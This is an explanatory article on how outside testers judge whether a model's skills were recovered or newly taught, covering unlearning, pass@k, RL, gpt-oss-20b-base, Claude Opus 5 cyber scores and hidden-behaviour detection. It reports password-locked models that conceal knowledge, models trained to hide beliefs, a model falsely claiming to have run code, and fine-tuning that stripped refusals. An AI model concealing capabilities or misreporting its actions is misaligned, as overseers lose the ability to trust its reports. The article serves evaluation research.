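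Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove because fine-tuning makes superficial changes. A commenter on their post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, suggested another explanation. Because the birthdays are random, the model may store each one separately, and retraining on some might not affect access to the others. The reply was that the dates of historical events also seem unconnected, yet retraining recovered them about as well as it did the exam questions.

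*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts and also found that unlearning affects knowledge from pre-training and knowledge from fine-tuning differently. This supports Deeb and Roger's explanation, but mixing invented birthdays into the pre-training data and then trying to unlearn them would test it more directly.

Another commenter thought the test might be too harsh. If someone cut all knowledge of Harry Potter out of a model, the gap might be so distinctive that a little retraining would restore the knowledge. The reply was that an attacker could use the gap too. By Deeb and Roger's definition, if the gap reveals the right answers, the information is still there.

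A low score on V is harder to interpret than a high one. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some may not uncover the rest. The post also raises the possibility of a model that resists fine-tuning and recalls the facts only when given a password. Such a model would pass Deeb and Roger's test even though it retained all its knowledge.

Trying a second recovery method helps, because one can fail where another succeeds. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that removing a direction from models' activations brought back knowledge after some unlearning methods. It reports no confirmed recovery after GradDiff, although Deeb and Roger had largely reversed that method's effects by fine-tuning.

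The approach also works only for knowledge that testers can divide into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that they could hardly do this for a skill such as programming, where learning from nearly any example helps with the others.

### Comparison with a model that never had the skill

When testers can't use independent facts to rule out teaching, they can measure how much the fine-tuning teaches. They give the same fine-tuning to a comparable model that never had the training they suspect the tested model had, and see how much that model improves.

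Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays. A Llama model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference may be partly luck, because they tried several training settings and took the best result.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) made a similar comparison with image models. After unlearning, the models got about 50% of the forgotten images right. Fine-tuning only on other images raised this to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had therefore restored something the unlearned models still contained.

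With a good comparison model, testers can estimate how much of a gain is recovery. Suppose fine-tuning raises the suspected model's score from 30% to 70% and the comparison model's from 30% to 45%. Then about 15 of the suspected model's 40-point gain are probably new learning, and the other 25 are probably recovery.

This comparison assumes that both models learn new material equally fast. A model that knows more about related subjects may learn faster even if it never had the skill, and the tester would mistake that for recovery. Outsiders also rarely have a close match for a commercial model such as Claude Opus 4.7.

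### Success within k attempts

Testers can also look for traces of a skill before any fine-tuning by giving the original model the same problem many times. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each has a success rate of p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% success rate looks incapable in an ordinary test, but in 100 attempts it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If fine-tuning later makes it succeed most of the time, the training has probably made an existing skill more reliable.

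Testers don't know the true success rate and have to estimate it. They usually run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a success:

estimated success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. *QuestA* (2025) recommends the formula that uses C(n, k) over putting c/n into the simpler formula, which gives an answer that is too low on average. With 4 successes in 200 attempts and k = 100, the simpler formula gives 87% and the recommended one gives 94%.

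A model given many attempts may also get the right answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability test with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached 100% within 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among those answers gives a 97% chance of solving a given problem within 100 attempts. Testers therefore need to read the successful solutions or use tasks that are hard to guess, such as writing programs that must pass several checks.

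Failure in every attempt doesn't prove that a skill is absent. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has about a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A password-locked model may also avoid the right answer however often someone asks.

### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Researchers have used success within k attempts to argue about what models gain from reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

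The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on mathematics problems that the team had kept out of its training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's success rate on single attempts, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about five percentage points. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, made existing reasoning more reliable but added nothing fundamentally new.

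They also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original solved 19 of those 20.

The mathematics results are less convincing than the programming ones because AIME problems have only 1,000 possible answers. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, enough for random guessing to find the right answer about 64% of the time. To check for this, they read solutions to the hardest problems. The original model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 in an easier set. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the checks cover few problems.

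Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It uses the same estimate but counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and another AI model judges the reasoning to be correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited the measure and found that it adds little for newer models. The average difference from the ordinary measure fell from 19.7 percentage points to 4.1 between two generations of models. The stricter measure was a reasonable response to the older results, but it can do little to settle the dispute for newer models.

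Other experiments found that training did extend what a model could solve. In *INFUSER* (2026), a trained Qwen3-8B outscored its base model on four mathematics tests at every number of attempts up to 128. On a test of general reasoning, however, the base model matched it after four attempts.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes both effects in one training run of a trillion-weight model. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while success in one attempt kept rising. The paper interprets the early rise as an expansion of the model's reasoning, but also describes the new patterns as "dormant" before training. Even a clear rise in success within 1,024 attempts can therefore be hard to classify, because the model may already have had the skill but used it too rarely for it to appear in testing.

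Differences in models' starting ability explain much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning has no successes to reward when every attempt at a problem fails, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs a new approach on these problems.

A model may also have all the parts of a skill without being able to combine them. Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to calculate f(g(x)), a combination they had never seen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that models with the component skills learned new combinations. In models without enough of those skills, training only made solutions the model could already produce more likely, and the untrained model matched the trained one within 32 attempts. But in *Select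 and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended combinations to longer problems only if the model had already seen some short ones.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The models performed each operation on its own almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each.

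| Model | Examples of combinations | One attempt, before reinforcement learning | Within 64 attempts, before | One attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% |

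With a hundred examples of combinations, every model succeeded sometimes, and reinforcement learning then made these successes much more common. Gemma improved even without the examples. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement, although none had appeared on the test problems.

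Testing the parts of a skill separately can also mislead. Some of Qu's models were trained on the second operation only as part of combinations. They almost always failed when tested on it alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions.

The models were tiny and the tasks artificial, but the explanation fits the larger experiments well. If the original model sometimes succeeds with sound reasoning, reinforcement learning probably made an existing skill more reliable. If it never succeeds, the training may have combined skills the model already had, which neither "recovered" nor "taught" describes very well.

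### The case of gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b that he had altered to undo the training that made it an assistant. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Morris first tried prompts, which did not work, and then turned to fine-tuning. He reasoned that if most of the pre-trained knowledge was still in the weights, a small change might make the model behave like a base model again.

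Morris added about 60 million weights, or 0.3% of the model's size, to only three of its layers and trained them on around 20,000 ordinary web documents. Training took four days on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

The altered model continued whatever text it received and no longer reasoned step by step by default. It also gave answers that OpenAI's version would refuse, including instructions for building a weapon. It sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot if the prompt looked like a conversation. It could also reason in OpenAI's chat format, though somewhat less well than before.

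The model's page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, says "this model is a base model". After questions and criticism on X, Morris clarified that he claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its original weights. A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next words, and models with different weights can have similar distributions.

Even this narrower claim is hard to check, because OpenAI has not released the base model. Morris chose the data and format to avoid teaching the model anything new, but fine-tuning on web documents teaches almost any model to imitate their style, so the change in style is weak evidence of recovery. A better test would be to give the same training to another assistant model whose base version is public, then compare the trained model's probabilities with the base version's.

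Text that the altered model has memorized is better evidence. Morris tried six excerpts from copyrighted books, and the model reproduced three of them word for word. It could hardly have guessed such long passages, so if they were not in the 20,000 documents, it must have learned them earlier. That would show that some of its earlier knowledge survived, but not that the model as a whole matched its earlier version.

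Some people doubted that gpt-oss had ever had an ordinary base model, and speculated that OpenAI had trained it from the start on other models' outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists pre-training and post-training as separate stages, so there was presumably a version of the model between them. But that version may not have written like a model trained on ordinary web text, in which case Morris's fine-tuning would have taught the model a style it never had.

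## What does a recovered skill reveal about how the model was trained?

Testers can use independent facts, comparison models and repeated attempts to help show that a model had a skill before they tried to recover it. They still have to explain how the model learned it. The developer may have trained the skill on purpose, or the model may have picked it up from ordinary text, practice on related tasks, or another model's answers. A skill is strong evidence of targeted training only if models without that training rarely have it.

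### How far a skill should change a tester's mind

Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change the probability that a developer aimed its training at a skill:

P(trained | skill) = P(skill | trained) · P(trained) / [P(skill | trained) · P(trained) + P(skill | untrained) · P(untrained)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(skill | untrained) is the chance that a model shows the skill if nobody trained it for that.

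Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the developer trained the skill, and expects to find the skill in 90% of models trained for it. All the figures in this example are invented. If 60% of comparable models show the skill without targeted training, finding it gives:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

If only 5% of them show it, the same finding gives:

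(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

The model did equally well in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how common the skill is among models that nobody trained for it. The starting estimate also matters. A tester who began 50% confident that the model had been trained for the skill would end at 60% in the first case and about 95% in the second.

It is hard to estimate how often models show a skill without targeted training, and the rate tends to rise as models improve. A skill that only specialised models had two years ago may now be common. Testers therefore need recent models of similar general ability, whose training they know about, for comparison, and there are few of those. A harder task can sometimes be more informative, if targeted training helps with it much more than general ability does.

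### Claude Opus 5 and hacking

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it wrote that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any such skill probably came from general improvements. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and on some tests nearly as good as Mythos 5. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure the models themselves.

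The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the new model closed.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 0.99 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a full exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 0.55 |
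| ExploitBench | Average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 0.87 |
| ExploitBench | Full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 0.75 |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.41 |

In OSS-Fuzz, a model looks for an unknown flaw in up-to-date open-source software and tries to exploit it. Anthropic used about 830 starting points in 228 projects and gave partial credit for causing a crash. The Firefox test covers 50 kinds of known crash, with five attempts at each. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages. The ExploitBench averages come from runs with a prompt to keep trying. The prompt had made only a small difference to Opus 5.

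Opus 5 therefore matched Mythos at finding flaws but was clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Even in the Firefox test, it made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 90.0% for Mythos.

The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller gap between the two models. It tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and the older Mythos Preview. On a simulated company network, the snapshot completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On an industrial control system, it did not finish the attack but averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

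These findings can both be right because the institute's networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Getting through these networks takes planning and persistence more than skill at writing difficult exploits. The networks also had no defenders to respond to the attack. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, doubted that the model belonged in the same category as Mythos but could see how the institute's tests had led to the conclusion that it did.

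### Where the hacking skill could have come from

Anthropic claimed less than some accounts suggest. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that the company had avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. Anthropic's wording, "did not deliberately train", is weaker because it allows for security material that was included by accident. Ordinary programming data contains many bug reports, and a coding exercise may involve repairing an insecure program.

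General coding skill is the simplest explanation for the model's ability to find flaws in source code, which is much like debugging. Anthropic reported that some of Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in coding tasks where the model works by itself. Opus 5 fell behind Mythos at writing working exploits, which takes techniques that most programmers never need. Mowshowitz suspects that Mythos is better at this partly because it is a larger model and partly because Opus 5 had no cyber training. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing the models' sizes and how much practice each had.

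General improvement may explain even the jump from 2 full exploits to 99 on ExploitBench, because gains at each step of an attack compound. Anthropic tested each of the 41 flaws five times under each of two conditions, or 410 runs in all, so the success rate rose from about 0.5% to 24%. If an exploit takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 59% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of runs. At 87% per step, it succeeds in about 25%.

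Opus 4.8 may also be a misleading baseline. Anthropic had tried to weaken the cybersecurity skills of Opus 4.7, and if any of that reduction carried over to Opus 4.8, part of the jump came from that restriction ending.

Another possible source is synthetic data. Anthropic says the training data for Opus 5 included material generated by other models, which it does not name. If Mythos was one of them, Opus 5 could have learned some of its skill from a model that was very good at hacking. Anthropic claims that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber abilities even when the material is mostly about other subjects. A student model often keeps up with its teacher on easier tasks and falls behind on the hardest ones, which is roughly what the table shows. The scores fit this explanation about as well as they fit general coding skill.

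Anthropic could also have trained Opus 5 on hacking without disclosing it, but there is little reason to think so. It would have had to make a false statement in a formal safety document, and Opus 5 would probably have come closer to Mythos on the Firefox test if it had been trained heavily on exploits. However, Anthropic benefits from the claim that it did no such training, because the claim supports its decision to sell Opus 5 with looser filters than Fable 5, and outsiders have no independent evidence for it.

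The invented figure of 60% seems closer to the truth for Opus 5 than 5% does. Strong programming models now appear to gain a lot of hacking skill as a side effect, so the scores should raise suspicion only slightly. But nobody can give a firm figure. Using Opus 5 as an example of a model that gained the skill without being trained for it would assume that Anthropic's claim is true.

### Tool formats and special tokens

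Outsiders can learn more about training from details that a model is unlikely to have picked up by accident, such as the format in which it requests tools. Many developers add special tokens to a model's vocabulary for this, for example a single token that marks the start of a request.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, extends GPT-4o's tokenizer with tokens for a chat format called harmony. The full vocabulary has 201,088 entries. OpenAI used this tokenizer in every stage of training, so the special tokens were in the vocabulary before training began. Their presence therefore shows which features OpenAI planned for, but doesn't show which ones it trained the model to use.

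Using a tool token in the right place when nobody has explained the format is much better evidence that the model was trained on examples of tool use. Developers usually process web pages so that a marker copied into ordinary text becomes a string of normal characters. A model that had only read about tool use online would therefore have had little chance to learn the special token. But a developer can convert another agent's transcripts into its own format, so correct use of the token doesn't reveal who produced the examples.

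The way a model uses its tools is less specific evidence of how it was trained. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the model searches for a supposed leak about itself, gets poor results, and then calls the browsing tool 27 more times in a row. This is clearly agent-like behaviour, but a model could learn such persistence from its own practice or by copying another agent.

### What odd tokens revealed about GPT-5

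*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the published weights of gpt-oss to investigate GPT-5, whose weights are private. The two models share most of their vocabulary, including some strange Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. The paper selected 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings and tested several OpenAI models by having them translate each one four times.

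GPT-5 reliably translated some phrases and always failed on others. Claude 4 translated them all, so the phrases were not inherently hard to understand. The likely explanation is that GPT-5 reads each phrase as a single token and can translate it only if that token appeared in its training data. The phrases that OpenAI's models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.448. That is compatible with GitHub being the source, but phrases common there are probably common elsewhere too.

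The same analysis was less successful at identifying stages of training. Some of the English tokens with the largest embeddings were words such as "code" and "settings". This might mean that OpenAI finished training with reinforcement learning on programming, or only that training generally changes the embeddings of such words more. A reader objected that embedding size depends on many factors, and that someone would have to vary them one at a time before drawing conclusions. Odd tokens can therefore show that a model saw a particular phrase, but they are poor evidence of what its developer was trying to teach it.

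### Reproduced training examples

A model may also repeat its training material. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open-weight models with only the opening of their chat format, and the models wrote whole questions and answers. The format first appears in post-training, so prompting with it tends to produce post-training material.

The researchers compared the results with the published training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model. Some differed from real examples only in a few numbers. A search for matching text would have missed at least 90% of these, so the researchers used a model that measures similarity of meaning.

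They also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to a Qwen base model. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This was surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to write the questions. Some questions had become about a million times more likely, rising from a probability of 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. Any model might produce a common textbook problem, but a large increase over the base model shows that something in the later training made the model more likely to produce that question.

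Barbero and colleagues could confirm the matches only because both models have public training data. Text from a Qwen model also looked like training examples, but they had nothing to check it against. Companies that serve a model through an API normally control the chat format too, which rules out this approach. However, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that people could still extract training data from ChatGPT, a closed model, after it had been trained to behave as an assistant.

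### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Someone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for its effects inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model fine-tuned on one subject carries a trace of it even while reading unrelated text. Their method works like this:

1. Give both versions of the model the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
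2. At each of the first five tokens, record the activations in the middle layer and subtract the original model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average these differences over all the texts.
4. Insert the average into a prompt that makes the model name related words. Also add it to the model's activations while it answers everyday questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed.
5. Give the words and answers to an AI agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was about and can test its guess by questioning both versions.

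The calculation in steps 2 and 3 is:

δⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

Here hⱼ stands for the activations at token j. If the fine-tuning had no consistent effect on unrelated text, the differences would mostly cancel out in the average. One test used a model trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The average difference pointed to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model respond to a request for a joke about a physicist with something like a baking manual.

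The team tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them when allowed five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also detected the preference for cats in a model that had been trained only on sequences of numbers.

Details were harder to recover. The agent got a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

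A serious weakness of the method is that it might find nothing in a commercial model whose developer taught it hacking or tool use alongside thousands of other tasks. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting that arises because every training example is about the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade rose above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace.

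Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on mixed data by comparing the model's scores for every possible next token before and after fine-tuning, then counting which tokens fine-tuning most often made more likely. Their method beat the older one at every mixture they tried, up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. They also applied it to a Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards and then trained to hide them. One pass over ordinary text turned up words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score higher if they include it. That would give an investigator a good start, but it missed many of the beliefs.

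Other researchers look at the weights directly. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its assistant version and found the directions in which training had changed the model most. They then checked which of a million conversations matched each direction most strongly. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emojis more often, in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

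OLMo's training data is public, so the traces could also be checked against it, and they proved uneven. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples, yet three directions related to them. No direction related to political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples. A trace is good evidence that the material was in the training data, but its absence does little to rule the material out.

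Even a clear trace of training doesn't reveal what a developer intended. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined models that behave differently on topics sensitive in China. It showed that the difference came from post-training, but not that anyone had deliberately trained the models to do this.

### Signs of agent training

The supposed simple tool discussed earlier completes long tasks once an outsider adds a scaffold. The company may have trained it as an agent. Alternatively, its training data may have included transcripts of agents at work, which are now common on the web, or the company may have trained it on another agent's outputs. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each sign would be under each explanation.

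| Sign | The company's own agent training | Public transcripts | Imitation of another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes long tasks with a scaffold | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Uses special tool tokens without instructions | Likely | Unlikely | Likely if the company converted the transcripts |
| Knows the names of the company's unpublished tools | Possible | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Uses another company's tool names by default | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
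| Reproduces tasks from a private training set | Possible | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Claims to have run code when it has no tools | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Success with a scaffold is the easiest evidence to observe, but among the least useful for inferring how a model was trained. Unpublished tool names are far more informative because a model can't have learned them from the web. The tester still has to confirm that the names are real, since a model can easily make up plausible ones. The date also matters, because once a company publishes its tool format, as OpenAI did with harmony, any later model may have learned it from public text.

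Recovering private training tasks from a model would be the best evidence that the company trained it through practice. An agent's transcripts show how it handled a task but usually not how the developer scored it, so a model that reproduces a task together with its scoring rules was probably trained on the task itself, not just on transcripts. The tester should then check whether the released model assigns the task a much higher probability than the base model does, as Barbero's team did.

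A model's false claims that it has run code show how ambiguous agent-like behaviour can be. Kane, Jiao and colleagues studied this habit in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They added weights to the model and trained only a small, random share of them on examples of the behaviour. A model that already has a habit should need fewer adjustable weights to show it openly.

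When only 5% of the weights could be adjusted, the false claims reached 64% of their level when all the weights could be adjusted. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. Qwen therefore already tended to make such claims, although the team had not seen this with its ordinary test prompts. Qwen might have learned this from training with real tools, where every request to run code is followed by a result. It could equally have learned it from transcripts in which an agent reports its results.

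A comparison model could help rule out imitation. Microsoft AI (2026) says it pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens without any text it had generated with language models, and tried to remove AI-written text from the material it collected. If a version from the end of pre-training had the same agent-like habit, imitation of AI transcripts would be an unlikely cause. If it lacked the habit, the cause could still be imitation, agent training or ordinary differences between the models.

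None of these signs would prove that the company meant to build an autonomous agent, since a developer may train a model on long tool-using tasks to make it better at answering single requests. They would still contradict a claim that the model had received no agent training, which is more precise and easier to test than a claim about the company's intent.

### What a failed recovery shows

Failure to find a skill is evidence against targeted training, but its strength depends on how reliably the test finds skills that are present. In the earlier example, 5% of models without targeted training show the skill. If the test finds it in 90% of models with that training, a failure lowers the probability of targeted training from 20% to about 3%. If the test finds it in only half of them, a failure lowers the probability to about 12%.

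The signs most specific to one kind of training are often hard to draw out, so failing to find them is weak evidence that the training didn't happen. Suppose a tester has a 30% chance of drawing out unpublished tool names from a model trained with them, and a 0.5% chance of seeming to find them in a model that wasn't. If the tester initially puts the probability of agent training at 20%, finding such names would raise it to about 94%, while finding none would lower it only to about 15%.

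Testers can estimate a method's reliability by trying it on models with a deliberately hidden skill or habit. Kane and colleagues tried this with five habits, and training 5% of the weights recovered four of them almost fully. The exception was laziness, which meant doing only some of the items on a list. Even the model with that hidden habit struggled to learn it. The difference between that model and an ordinary one was clearest when the researchers trained between 10% and 50% of the weights, so a tester who tried only 5% could easily have missed the habit.

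According to *AuditBench* (2026), some ways of training a hidden behaviour into a model make it consistently harder to find than others. A detection method that works on one set of test models may therefore do much worse on a commercial model that was trained differently.

When a strong attempt to recover a skill fails, the skill is probably absent or very hard to reach, but the reason may remain unknown. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the company's own fine-tuning did not bring gpt-oss-120b to OpenAI's "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data, which could explain the biology result, but so could the general weaknesses that held the model back in cybersecurity. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would need to put a version trained on unfiltered data through the same fine-tuning.

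A missing skill also doesn't show that the developer never tried to teach it. OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while a Llama model of similar size solved 80.6%. Yet mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7% of the fine-tuning examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled from OLMo's data.

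## What access do outside testers need, and what do they get?

Many of the most informative tests of a restricted model require access that only its developer can grant, such as permission to fine-tune it, a copy of its weights, or a version without the restriction. In late 2026, the leading American companies let outsiders fine-tune only their older or smaller closed models. Government institutes and approved security teams get considerably more access.

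### What each kind of access can test

Ordinary use in this table means sending prompts and adding one's own scaffold.

| Restriction | Ordinary use | Fine-tuning service | Full weights | Version without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or fallback | How often it blocks requests, and whether jailbreaks get past it | Refusals trained into the model, but not the filter | The model's unfiltered skill, but not the filter | The full score, which the recovered fraction requires |
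| Missing tool or component | Whether a replacement works through text | Whether training helps the model use a replacement | Whether a rebuilt part works when attached | Little, unless the developer also supplies the part |
| Skill hidden by training | A minimum level of skill | Whether a few good examples bring the skill back | The same, plus the effect of changing activations | The full skill, if only refusals hid it |
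| Unlearned or omitted knowledge | Whether prompts draw out anything that remains | Whether retraining on some facts restores others | How much training it takes to restore the subject | Little, unless this version kept the knowledge |
| Smaller distilled model | The gap with the larger model, if both are on sale | How quickly the small model learns more | Skills left over from the larger model's weights | The small model's unfiltered skill only |

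Full weights are the most useful access for testing most restrictions, but they don't help anyone test a filter, which is separate software on the developer's servers. Someone with a copy of Fable's weights could measure everything the model can do and still not know how hard it is for an ordinary user to get past its filters. A fine-tuning service has a similar limit, because training might stop a model from refusing a request that a filter on the same servers still blocks.

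A developer can supply a version "without safeguards" by switching off the filters alone, or by also leaving out the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic calls a version with no safeguards at all "helpful-only". Comparing it with the fully trained version helps show whether a model won't do a task or can't. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused, so the test didn't measure its ability. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed, which is much better evidence that the model couldn't do it.

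A helpful-only version can mislead a tester if the restriction came earlier in training. If a developer leaves virology papers out of pre-training, every later version lacks that knowledge, including the one without safeguards. The tester would then record a low score for that version and conclude that the developer had withheld almost nothing. Switching off the filters on Claude Opus 4.7 would not undo the reduction in capability that Anthropic attempted during training.

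### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

Fine-tuning is one of the best ways to find a model's hidden skills, but OpenAI is ending outsiders' access to it, and outsiders' access at Anthropic has lapsed. Google has been expanding access.

| Developer | Models | Methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Training on demonstrations | Recent customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
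| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on 3.5 Flash | No Gemini 4 model |
| Anthropic | None on Amazon Bedrock | None | AWS retired the one Claude model it offered for fine-tuning |

OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations for fine-tuning in May 2026. In July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including their fine-tuned versions, shut down on 14 January. A researcher who fine-tunes one of these models in December therefore has only a few weeks to test it.

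OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples. That is few enough for most attempts to recover a hidden skill, but it prevents a tester from measuring the effect of a single example. More seriously, OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks its deployment if it fails too often in any of them. If a tester removes a model's refusals, OpenAI may block the model before the tester can measure it. The block would suggest that the training had changed the model's behaviour, but the tester still wouldn't know how much skill had come back.

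Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general access to training on demonstrations for three Gemini 3 models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. Google also offers reinforcement learning. In June, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed it for Gemini 3.5 Flash only. The customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring the answers, such as Python code that gives each answer a value from −1 to 1. Google Cloud suggests that dozens to a few hundred prompts are often enough. Reinforcement learning suits a tester who can recognise a correct program but has no good examples to train on.

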